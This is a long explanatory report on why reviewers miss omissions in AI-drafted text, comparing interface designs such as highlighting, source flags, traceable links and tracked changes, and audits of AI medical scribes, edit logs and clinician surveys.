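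If highlighting also makes readers neglect unmarked text in documents, it could help them catch more flaws in total but fewer omissions. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 overt errors and 100 omissions, and readers without highlights catch 30% of each. A highlighter then marks 75 of the overt errors and 10 of the omissions, perhaps by colouring a nearby sentence. The figure of 75 is realistic, since a detector tested in *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found at least part of 74.9% of the false or unsupported passages that people had marked in AI text. Readers now catch 80% of the marked flaws, but they read the rest less carefully and catch only 20% of the unmarked ones. They therefore catch 65 overt errors, up from 30, but only 26 omissions, down from 30.

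| Flaw | Caught without highlights | Marked and caught | Unmarked and caught | Total caught with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 overt errors | 30 | 60 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 65 |
| 100 omissions | 30 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 26 |
| All 200 flaws | 60 | 68 of 85 | 23 of 115 | 91 |

With the highlighter, readers catch about 50% more flaws overall but fewer omissions. A company that measured only the total would call the highlighter a success and overlook the drop. Omissions also make up about two thirds of the flaws readers miss (74 of 109), up from half.

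The result depends on how much attention people withdraw from unmarked text. Highlighting lowers the catch rate for omissions whenever

*(share marked × catch rate when marked) + (share unmarked × catch rate when unmarked) < original catch rate*

In this example, that happens if the catch rate for unmarked omissions falls from 30% to below about 24%. If the highlighter marks no omissions, any drop in attention is enough. The overall gain also shrinks when omissions are more common, as they are in most audits of AI-drafted medical notes. If 140 of the 200 flaws were omissions, the total caught would rise from 60 to only about 75.

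None of the experiments described here measured this trade-off. Galletta's team measured how readers neglected unmarked errors, but those errors were words on the page, not omissions. The code-review experiment didn't separate omissions from other flaws, and the Accenture tool marked the omissions itself. A direct test would give readers the same drafts with and without highlights, then separately count the marked errors, unmarked errors and omissions they caught.

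## Interfaces that show what was removed or changed

A review screen can highlight an omitted sentence in the source document, since it can't be highlighted in the draft. Other designs grey out less important words instead of removing them, ask the user to approve each change, or show several answers side by side. Most trials of these designs have tested them on wrong content, and the main exception had only three reviewers.

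### Noticing before correcting

Guidelines for AI products usually tell designers to make mistakes easy to dismiss or correct. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) argue that this advice is incomplete, because users have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. They call an interface AI-resilient if it helps people notice what a system has kept, cut or changed, and gives them enough context to judge whether that suits them, all without much extra effort.

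A fact missing from a summary is like a real email that a spam filter has hidden. Users can easily see and delete junk mail that reaches the inbox, but they won't see a real message in the spam folder unless they look there. To find a missing fact, they may have to search the whole source document.

A second AI model could report the omissions. Glassman and colleagues object that users would then have to check that model's choices too, but they accept that it might help people catch more problems.

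They believe one existing interface fully meets their standard, and all three of them helped to build it. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) describes this interface, which keeps the whole original text and shows the less important words in grey. A language model shortens each sentence in several rounds, keeping it grammatical. The earlier the model cuts a word, the lighter its grey, and words it never cuts stay black. If the software faded "above 60 °C" in the pump note, an engineer could still read the limit without first having to suspect that one existed.

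Eighteen people used the software to answer reading questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. They scored higher than with plain text and took about eight minutes instead of nine and a quarter. When the software instead faded words according to how common they were, people scored lower than with plain text, so it matters which words are faded.

Gu and colleagues didn't test how often people noticed that the software had faded something important, but one participant complained that it had faded transition words. A reader of an ordinary summary couldn't have known that the software had removed them. Another participant wanted to hide the grey words altogether, and a reader who skips them could miss the temperature limit just as if the software had deleted it. Fading also doesn't shorten the text, so it is a poor substitute for a summary of an hour-long meeting.

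*Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) applies the same approach to legal work. It reports interviews with legal experts that used prototypes designed to retrieve and redisplay existing text.

### Marking the missing sentences in the source

*CARE* keeps the AI-written medical summary and adds flags for the clinician checking it. Blue flags mark source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary, and red flags mark summary sentences that seem unsupported.

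To place the blue flags, a language model (GPT-5-mini) rates each source sentence as essential, relevant or not relevant, and rates whether the summary covers it fully, partly or not at all. The model gives each rating five times, and the software averages them into an importance score and a missing-content score, both from 0 to 1. The software flags a sentence only if both scores reach their thresholds.

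The thresholds can be very low, as in one worked example that used 0.15 for importance and 0.05 for missing content. A sentence could pass both thresholds if the model rated it relevant in two of five ratings and rated it only partly covered by the summary just once. The software flagged six of the 38 turns in that conversation, including both true omissions.

The researchers chose the thresholds using sample documents in which a stronger model, GPT-5, had labelled the omissions. They tested pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the pair that flags the whole source. A pair passed if the sample gave enough evidence that its flags would miss at most 15% of the omissions in an average document. The researchers stopped at the first pair that failed, then chose the pair with the fewest flags from those that had passed.

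This procedure gives 95% confidence that the flags will miss no more than 15% of omissions, averaged over documents like those in the sample. It needs at least 19 sample documents, because thresholds that miss 15% of omissions would still have a 5.4% chance (0.85¹⁸) of missing none in 18 documents. With 19 documents, the chance falls to 4.6%, below the 5% limit.

The researchers had to set the two thresholds together. When they set the importance threshold alone and then added an untested threshold for missing content, the software missed 19% to 50% of omissions, depending on document type.

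The guarantee doesn't promise that any particular document is complete. In the three collections with the longest documents, the software left at least one omission unflagged in 56% to 94% of documents. It also flagged most of the source:

| Type of document | Average source sentences | Average flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 2 | 26% |
| Consultations | 52 | 15 | 29% |
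| Hospital stays | 115 | 71 | 62% |
| Discharge records | 359 | 236 | 66% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 122 | 72% |

A clinician who reads 236 flagged sentences has read most of the discharge record. About 19% of the flagged sentences repeated something the software had already flagged. Strict labelling may also partly explain the high number of flags, since GPT-5's omission rates per sentence were 44% to 61% in the three long collections, compared with 9% and 11% in the other two.

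### What the flags found and what the clinicians found

Three clinicians tested the software by reviewing 25 documents each, from consultations and hospital stays. They saw flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random. In every review, they highlighted source sentences that they considered important and missing from the summary, then edited it.

| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
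| Omissions flagged by the software or highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Coverage rose to 79.0%, but an omission counts as covered once the software flags it, even if the clinician ignores the flag, so this figure doesn't measure how many omissions the clinicians noticed. Their own highlights are a better measure. These rose by about 10 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.08).

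The published averages allow a fuller breakdown of the reviews with flags:

| Who found the omission | Share of omissions |
|---|---|
| Both the software and the clinician | 38.0% |
| Only the clinician | 22.3% |
| Only the software | 18.7% |
| Neither | 21.0% |

The software correctly flagged 56.7% of the omissions, but the clinicians left about a third of those unhighlighted. They may have overlooked the flags, or looked at the flagged sentences and decided that the summary didn't need them.

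This breakdown also gives a rough test of whether flags make people neglect unmarked text. The software missed 43.3% of the omissions, and the clinicians found about half of those by themselves (22.3 ÷ 43.3 = 52%), close to the 50.4% of all omissions they had found without any flags. These rates give no sign that the clinicians searched the unmarked text less carefully, although the omissions the software missed may have been easier than average for people to find.

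The differences between clinicians were larger than the effect of the flags. Without flags, one found 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third 20%. With flags, they found 71%, 76% and 33%. All three co-wrote the paper, so they aren't a neutral sample.

GPT-5's labels also make these rates hard to interpret. GPT-5 used a human-written summary of each document as a guide to which source sentences mattered, then checked whether the AI summary covered them. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, but by GPT-5's labels only 15% of their highlights were true omissions. The software's flags were little better, at 18%. Either the clinicians highlighted far too much, or GPT-5 applied a much narrower definition of an omission.

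The flags didn't lead to noticeably more complete summaries either. GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries, and by its labels, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians didn't score the final summaries, so this result also depends on GPT-5's labels being accurate. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, in which case the flags would have had little effect on those summaries.

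The trial also provides some evidence on whether omissions are harder to catch than wrong content. Without flags, clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences. These rates are close but hard to compare, because highlighting a source sentence is easier than changing a summary, and a clinician who rewrites a sentence for style may remove an error without noticing it.

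### Links between a summary and its source

Links between a summary and its source can help readers compare the two without software deciding what is important. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) put an AI summary of a medical note beside the note. When a reader points at a phrase in the summary, the interface highlights the matching passage in the note.

Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, answered questions about notes whose summaries contained errors an AI had actually made. With links, they gave 28 correct answers out of 40, compared with 5 out of 40 without them, and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. The questions were deliberately tricky, and a correct answer required choosing every right option from a list of five, which partly explains the low score without links. But people had both texts in either case,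 so having the source available wasn't enough for them to answer reliably.

Without the links, people were wrong far more often but about as confident. On summaries that experts had checked for errors, 90% of answers were correct with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The errors were contradictions and unsupported additions, not omissions. A reader who follows links from the summary to the source will never reach a passage the summary left out. But the software also links the source to the summary. Holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary covers, so any passage that isn't highlighted is a possible omission. With the shortened pump note, the passages on the pressure test, the worn seal and the delivery time would be highlighted, but the sentence with the 60 °C limit would not.

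This display would work well for a short source, but a summary of a long record should leave most of the record dark. The reader would still have to decide which dark passages matter, which is what the *CARE* software tries to do. Kambhamettu and colleagues turned the display off by default to avoid overwhelming readers, and didn't test whether it helped people find omissions. Two participants did notice source passages that they wanted explained but that the summary hadn't covered.

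Wrong links could also hide an omission. Experts judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, and some of the others connected a claim to only part of the relevant source text. If the software linked the whole sentence about fitting a seal to the words "new seal" in a summary, it would highlight the sentence even though the summary left out the temperature limit. Kambhamettu and colleagues also warn that links could discourage people from reading the whole source. Checking one summary and its links took experts 10 to 25 minutes, even though a typical source had only about 300 words.

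### Tracked changes

When the output is an edited version of the user's own text, software can show every insertion and deletion. Word processors have done this for decades, but chatbots often return a complete new version. For *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 American office workers. Most of those who edited with a chatbot moved its suggestions into their own draft by hand, but 17% copied the entire new version.

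The team built an editor called InkSync, in which the model must propose each change as a passage from the document and its replacement. The software discards a proposal if the passage doesn't exactly match the user's text. Otherwise, it shows the words that the change would add and delete, and waits for the user to accept or dismiss it. An engineer who asked for punctuation fixes would see if the model also tried to change "thinks" to "found" and "may be" to "is". The software compares the words itself, so it doesn't rely on the model's description of its changes.

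In one test, 35 people used InkSync to customize emails about holidays in unfamiliar destinations. The researchers had the model alternate between ordinary suggestions and ones with subtle factual errors.

| Help given | Inaccurate edits kept out or caught |
|---|---|
| Tracked changes only | 23.4% |
| Tracked changes, a warning when an edit added information, and suggested web searches | 43.5% |
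| All of these, plus a later audit of the AI-written text | 73% |

With tracked changes alone, people accepted about three quarters of the inaccurate edits, even though the software asked them to approve each one. Showing a change therefore doesn't ensure that people judge it well.

The warnings and searches nearly doubled the share of inaccurate edits that people kept out, but some of the improvement may come from practice, because participants seem to have done the task without warnings first. The main results also don't include how many accurate edits people rejected, so the warnings may have made people more likely to reject any edit, accurate or not.

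Laban and colleagues tested added facts, so their results may underestimate how well tracked changes work for silent edits and deletions. Someone who has never been to Madagascar has to look up a false claim about it, but the engineer who wrote the pump note already knows that the inspector only suspected a worn seal, and only needs to see that the model changed that detail. However, InkSync warns users only when an edit adds information, so if a model cut the 60 °C limit, the engineer would see the words struck out but get no warning.

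Long lists of changes are a problem for any such display. InkSync users started only about two checks for every six suggestions, and each check took an average of 44 seconds. At that rate, checking 60 changes would take 44 minutes, and many people would probably start accepting them in bulk. Glassman and colleagues make a similar point about updated terms and conditions, which most people scroll through without much thought. A model that rewrites every sentence makes this worse, because the one important change is harder to find among dozens of harmless ones.

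Tracked changes also work only when the output resembles the original. If software compared a 40-page report with its one-page summary, it would show nearly the whole report as deleted.

### Checklists of required content

A checklist can reveal an omission even when the reader has no source document. Before reading a shortened maintenance note, an engineer could list what such a note should contain, such as test results, known faults, operating limits and the delivery time for parts. It is better to write the list first because, in the bicycle experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, people who had read a description tended to name the features it mentioned when asked what mattered.

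In the Accenture experiment, giving people a list of exactly what was missing tripled the share of omissions they detected. An ordinary checklist only shows what to look for, and a reviewer can tick "operating limits" after seeing some other limit, or without looking at all. Requiring the reviewer to point to the sentence that meets each requirement would make it harder to tick an item wrongly. The list-then-check method for automated reviewers uses a similar rule.

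No experiment described here gave people a fixed checklist for reviewing AI drafts and counted the omissions they caught. Such a test should include omissions that aren't on the list. In the fault-tree experiments, people didn't allow enough for causes missing from the diagram, and reviewers could make the same mistake with a checklist.

### Comparing several outputs

Users who have neither a source they can check nor a checklist can ask for several answers and compare them. Blind people already do this with AI image descriptions, often by running the same image through more than one app. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested software that does the comparison for them (*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*).

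Fifteen blind or low-vision people judged descriptions of nine images. For some images they had one description, and for others a list of nine descriptions from three AI models. For the rest, software merged the nine descriptions into one that kept the disagreements ("the chair is red, pink, or magenta") and added a summary of where the models agreed and differed. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims.

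| Result | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged as false or speculative | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged nearly five times as many claims with the merged version as with one description, but that doesn't mean their catch rate rose fivefold. The merged version draws on nine descriptions, which contain more claims, and probably more errors, than one. Some of the false or speculative claims people flagged in it may not have appeared in a single description.

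The study also didn't count how many omissions people noticed. It defined an unreliable claim as one that was incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion, and the researchers classed "I feel like something's missing" as an irrelevant comment. Even so, participants with only one description gave missing details as the reason for 13 of their 24 flags. One complained that a description of a medicine left out the dose and ingredients. Another knew that the image was a graph and asked why the description didn't mention its horizontal axis. They could notice these gaps without a second description because they knew what they wanted from the image.

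When people had several descriptions, they based 209 of their 219 flags on inconsistencies. Comparing descriptions can expose an omission. One participant learned that a photo of a dragonfly was out of focus from the only model that mentioned it. But inconsistencies can also make people distrust a correct description. Another participant flagged a correct reference to Romania on a map because some descriptions omitted it.

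Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list of nine descriptions was too much to process. Screen readers read text aloud in order, so people had to remember earlier descriptions while listening to later ones.

Comparison also fails when all the answers share a flaw. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one, two or three AI passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct answer was the United Kingdom, but some passages said Germany. Of the 19 people who had chosen the right answer beforehand and then read only wrong passages, 18 switched to the wrong answer. Some may have been reporting what the passages said, since the researchers presented the question as a reading test.

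When the passages disagreed, more people kept their original answer. Disagreement also improved people's understanding when they had two passages, but not three. With three, some people simply followed the majority. Several drafts from one model could easily leave out the same fact, and their agreement would then make readers less likely to suspect the omission.

Disagreement between responses may not make people more sceptical. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing several responses had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people considered the system. Participants did compare the responses to check them, but one thought the disagreement made the system seem more knowledgeable.

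Even if seeing several answers makes people more sceptical, they may reject good output along with bad. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes testing each interface with a reliable system, then making that system less reliable, and reporting results for both periods. Without results from the reliable period, a design that only discourages people from using AI could seem to protect them from errors.

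### When there is nothing to compare

Answers with a narrowed scope are the hardest case for these designs because they can match their sources perfectly. Glassman once searched Google for how the chance of having fraternal twins changes with the mother's age. The AI answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for age groups over 35. A second box on the page gave the same figures, which looked like independent confirmation but came from the same website.

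The website's figures covered only people who had used assisted reproductive technology, in which doctors often transfer more than one embryo. The website's rate for women under 35 was even higher, but neither answer included it. A link from each figure to its source would have shown that the figure was accurate, but Glassman found the problem only by opening the page and reading the text around the highlighted passage.

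Comparing two answers worked better for a search about how much folate to take during pregnancy. One recommended dose was ten times the other, so Glassman opened both sources and found that the larger dose was for pregnancies at higher risk of a particular birth defect. Two answers from the same source would have shown no discrepancy to investigate.

The user's request can sometimes serve as the original. An interface could split "get the pump running at 75 °C by next week" into its parts and show which sentence of the answer deals with each one. The deadline would have no matching sentence, so the engineer would see that the answer left it out. But this wouldn't have helped with the search about twins, because fertility treatment wasn't in the request.

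## Deployed systems: audits, edit logs, surveys and incidents

Some of the best evidence about deployed products comes from AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations. With the recording or transcript, an auditor can find what a note left out as well as what it got wrong. Such audits show how many flaws reach the doctor, but not how many the doctor catches. Edit logs and staff surveys provide evidence of what happens after the doctor receives the draft, but they can't be used to count flaws that nobody noticed.

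### A census of three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. Of the consultations, 102 were simulated British and American appointments from existing collections, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The same team also tested LLM judges on medical notes.

Language models searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a different particular kind of error each time and once for anything else, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. A filter dropped the less important ones. Two models from different companies reviewed the remaining 5,898, with instructions to reject an error if the note was at all defensible, and a third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings but only about 265 distinct errors, because different searches could find the same one. At least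 one finding remained in 177 notes (31.3%).

| In the consultation | In the note | What could alert the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone call, so no examination | Examination findings, including a description of a rash | Knowing that it was a telephone call |
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg, up to four times a day | Remembering the dose, or knowing the usual one |
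| An inaudible answer about allergies | An aspirin allergy | Remembering the answer |
| An ECG (a heart tracing) still to be arranged | An ECG done that day | Remembering the plan |
| A likely diagnosis of gastroenteritis | The advice that follows from it, but no diagnosis | Expecting a diagnosis in the note |

Only the last of these errors is an omission. The others are visible in the note, but they look like ordinary entries, and a doctor who signs it hours later may have only memory to check them against. Fox and colleagues suspect that doctors overlook such errors, but they didn't test this.

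Some of the errors may be less common in clinics. The scribes had no patient records, so they sometimes invented a name or sex, and in one case named a patient "Gemzar", after a chemotherapy drug. They also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. Excluding the invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes had a verified error.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also upheld all 13 rejected findings that the researchers had mixed in. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake.

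The researchers reviewed 115 of the notes again to measure the effect of the strict instructions. This time, they told one of the models to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note was filed. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The figure of one note in three therefore reflects a strict standard for what counts as an error, and a hospital can learn little from a vendor's error rate without knowing the standard used.

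### How common omissions are

Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in the census, far below their share in earlier audits. In Biro's *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, which is separate from the experiment on patient messages, trainee doctors read scripted consultations aloud to two AI scribes and flagged errors in the notes. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave seven scribes recordings of eight acted consultations and compared the notes with a checked transcript. The table also includes doctors' reviews of notes about their own patients, from the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

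| Audit | Material | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts | 86.3% |
| Draper and colleagues | Eight acted consultations, seven scribes | 83.8% |
| Biro | Scripted consultations, two scribes | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated appointments, five scribes | 76.3% |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | 356 notes from real appointments | 45% |
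| Fox and colleagues | 142 consultations, three scribes | 23.1% |

The census figure is low partly because the review was strict. The reviewing models kept 24.6% of the possible errors found in the search for invented content, but only 6.1% of those found in the search for omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter had been rejected because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

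But strictness can't explain the whole gap. Only 31.1% of the proposed errors in the 115 notes were omissions, so even a reviewer who accepted every one would have reported a share well below 54%. The searches probably contributed to the gap too, because only one of the eleven targeted searches looked for omissions, and an invented fact found by several searches was counted several times.

The 45% comes from 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who reported 64 omissions, 41 invented details, 33 misused details from the conversation and four cases of bias. They usually reviewed a note about four hours after the appointment, and counted as an omission anything they would have included in a note they wrote themselves. That definition might explain the lower share, because an auditor with a transcript can count details that a doctor would have left out on purpose.

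That difference should affect serious errors less. Omissions made up 30% of the serious errors the Davis doctors reported (7 of 23), compared with 60% of those in the audit by Draper and colleagues. We would expect this gap if doctors working from memory overlook omissions more than other errors. However, the evidence is weak, because the two studies used different scribes and severity scales, and the Davis doctors reported only seven serious omissions.

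Omissions are also common in notes that people write. Fox and colleagues checked clinicians' notes for one collection of simulated consultations and found 1,030 discrepancies, 56% of which were missing facts. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in a direct comparison, AI omitted less than clinicians but invented more.

It isn't clear whether AI scribes make notes better or worse overall. UW Medicine (2026) describes a test in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five appointments. Fox and colleagues report that raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality. At an Australian hospital, however, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found slightly higher scores for AI notes than for clinicians' notes, with one of the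 largest gains in thoroughness. The American comparison deserves more weight because, in the Australian study, a senior clinician on the project team scored only 18 pairs of notes.

### What remains after a doctor's review

Because drafts tend to contain more omissions than other errors, more omissions will remain after review even if doctors catch the same share of each. The largest sentence-by-sentence audit gives an idea of how many. Asgari and colleagues, who work with a vendor, had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes for omissions and hallucinations (invented content). The next table uses the error rates and shares of major harm that O'Kane and colleagues report. It assumes that a reviewer catches a third of each kind of error, roughly what physicians managed with flawed replies to patients.

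| Per 100 sentences | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 3.45 | 1.47 |
| Remaining after review | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| Share that could cause major harm | 16.7% | 44% |
| Remaining and potentially harmful | 0.38 | 0.43 |

More than twice as many omissions as hallucinations remain. The reviewer would have to catch 72% of omissions to bring them down to the number of hallucinations.

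In the last row, hallucinations appear to do slightly more harm, but the two columns have different denominators. Omissions are counted per 100 sentences of transcript, and hallucinations per 100 sentences of note. A transcript usually has more sentences than its note. If it is more than about 12% longer than the note, harmful omissions outnumber harmful hallucinations. If it is twice as long, there are 4.6 remaining omissions per 100 sentences of note, of which 0.77 are potentially harmful.

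Draper and colleagues found a similar pattern before any review. Four doctors rated the severity of each error, and only 5.3% of omissions reached the top two levels, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of other factual mistakes. Omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the severe errors.

This calculation assumes that doctors catch serious and trivial errors equally often. If they notice a missing allergy more often than a missing hobby, fewer harmful omissions will remain than calculated. The same is true of hallucinations, so the comparison between omissions and hallucinations changes only if an error's seriousness helps doctors notice one kind more than the other.

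### Two error rates for the same notes

An audit's result depends heavily on who or what checks for errors. Fox and colleagues describe a 2026 study of 385 consultations in five countries by Bergman and colleagues, who all work for the vendor whose AI scribe they tested. Clinicians working without software found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%.

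Neither figure is the true rate, because each mixes real errors that the reviewer caught with sound notes that the reviewer wrongly flagged:

*reported rate = (true rate × catch rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)*

We can work backwards from the reported rate if we assume the other two. The assumptions in this table are invented, but not far-fetched.

| Reviewer | Reported rate | Assumed catch rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Implied true rate |
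|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 6.2% | 30% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Clinicians | 6.2% | 30% | 5% | 4.8% |
| Automated reviewer | 24.4% | 80% | 5% | 25.9% |
| Automated reviewer | 24.4% | 80% | 20% | 7.3% |

A small change in the automated reviewer's false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimate of how many flawed notes the clinicians missed. They missed at least three quarters if the reviewer raised no false alarms, but may have missed few if most of its extra findings were false alarms. Checking the notes that only the reviewer flagged would show which is closer.

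Even that check would be difficult, because clinicians disagree about what counts as an error. In another study by Bergman's group, ten clinicians judged whether possible documentation errors were real, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Fox and colleagues also describe a third vendor study, in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as unsupported.

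### What edit logs record

Many scribes record how much a clinician changes each draft, but the same entry in a log can have very different causes:

| What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The draft was fine | No edit |
| The draft left out an allergy, and the doctor didn't notice | No edit |
| The doctor noticed, and added the allergy later in the hospital's record system | No edit |
| The doctor restored the allergy in the draft | Words added |
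| The doctor added an examination finding that nobody had said aloud | Words added |
| The doctor disliked the phrasing | Words replaced |

At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, and 14.9% of the 960 notes in the log had no edits. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists edited far more than the family doctors, changing a median of 34.4% of the words in each note, but they reported no errors in any of the 26 notes they assessed. Much of their editing must have had a purpose other than correcting errors, unless the assessed notes were unusually good.

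The largest edit log comes from a Swedish healthcare company. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, by Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, found that clinicians spent a median of 93 seconds editing a note, and that this did not fall significantly with experience. The analysis excluded 138,196 notes with an editing time of zero, so the steady median doesn't establish that clinicians stayed careful. They may have used the excluded notes unchanged, edited them in the record system or thrown them away, and the log doesn't show which.

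The 93 seconds may also include time spent on other things. Sanmark and colleagues measured the interval from the first edit to the last, so if a doctor corrected one word, took a phone call and then corrected another, the call would count as editing time. A doctor who read the draft carefully for two minutes and then changed one character could have an editing time of zero.

Studies that compare AI drafts with signed notes leave out discarded drafts, even though discarding a draft may be the strongest sign that someone noticed its flaws. In the emergency departments studied in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, clinicians started 17,780 recordings, but only 13,400 led to a signed AI-generated note. Some of the other 4,380 may have failed for technical reasons, and others may have produced drafts that the clinician rejected.

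The content of the edits is more informative than their number. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Each passage could fall into several categories:

| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
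| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Certainty, such as "due to" becoming "likely due to" | 4.1% |

So clinicians edit for substance as well as style, correcting doses, narrowing diagnoses and removing symptoms the patient doesn't have. The low figure for certainty could mean that scribes rarely overstate a diagnosis, or that clinicians rarely notice when scribes do. The census suggests that overstatement is fairly common, at least for plans recorded as completed actions, but the two studies covered different products and patients.

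Edits can't show how many omissions clinicians caught either. Guo and colleagues compared drafts with final notes but not with what people said in the room, so they couldn't tell whether the scribe had missed an added fact or nobody had said it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274. These additions don't necessarily mean the scribe missed something, because doctors may have added information that nobody said aloud. One doctor in Memon's study had to add things "because I don't necessarily say everything".

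Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said they edited the drafts to restore missing or misplaced details, correct errors and rewrite text to suit their specialty. Some used the AI scribe only for sections they considered reliable. Clinicians therefore do notice some omissions, but in interviews they can report only the ones they remember noticing.

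Statistics about unedited text can also mislead. Memon and colleagues compared the wording of 21 of the scribe's drafts with the final notes and found an average overlap of 58%. In their abstract, they describe this as clinicians accepting 58% of the scribe's outputs without modification, but the average could be 58% even if doctors had changed every draft.

To measure a catch rate in practice, researchers would need the recording, the draft and the signed note. An independent reviewer would list the errors in the draft, then count how many the doctor had corrected. The reviewer would miss some errors, but this would bias the estimate only if the doctor catches those errors at a different rate from the rest. Fox and colleagues propose a similar study using the errors from their census.

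### What staff report

Surveys can show why people don't check, but they also miss errors that nobody noticed. In the Australian trial, 43 of the 100 clinicians answered a survey, and 47% of respondents said they had seen hallucinations. Examples included drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status that nobody had discussed. Even so, 88% thought the scribe produced good notes.

The 47% isn't an error rate, because clinicians who used the scribe more had more chances to see a mistake. Orthopaedic staff averaged seven consultations with it, and endocrinologists averaged 162. Suppose one note in ten contains a hallucination and doctors notice a third of them. The chance that a doctor sees at least one is

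*1 − (1 − 0.1 × ⅓)ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of consultations. That gives 21% after seven consultations and more than 99% after 162. Two departments could therefore give very different answers about the same product.

In the interviews, one doctor found unfamiliar text in a draft note and couldn't remember whether the events had happened, but accepted it anyway: "I'm just trusting what it wrote down". The doctor added that checking everything could take as long as writing the note. Clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* likewise said that editing and proofreading sometimes cancelled out the time saved. In such cases, a better warning would help little unless it also made checking quicker.

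Doctors may become less able to catch omissions from memory as they write fewer of their own notes. Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotes about clinicians who don't recognise their own notes or remember a patient at the next visit. Anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but without the recording, a doctor who has forgotten the visit has no better chance than a stranger of spotting an omission.

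Doctors' ratings of completeness have the same limitation. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated 494 AI-drafted notes, scoring 86.6% favourably for accuracy and 82.5% for thoroughness. The slightly lower score for thoroughness shows that they noticed some gaps. But a doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned weight loss will not mark the note down for omitting it.

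Outside medicine, some evidence suggests that people check only what they already distrust. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning made students more likely to check its summaries, but had no significant effect on how often they checked its mathematics. Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others blamed the time limit.

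Workplaces may also fail to reward checking. According to a March 2026 study reported in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the main reason service workers didn't validate AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. An omission is especially easy to ignore in such a workplace, because a manager who reads only the finished document may not see it either.

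### Altered quotations and invented court cases

Some AI errors are noticed only after publication, by someone other than the author. *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects public discussion, was published with more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations produced by AI, despite its author's knowledge of the subject. The author acknowledged the errors in May 2026. According to Axios, the New York Times had found them.

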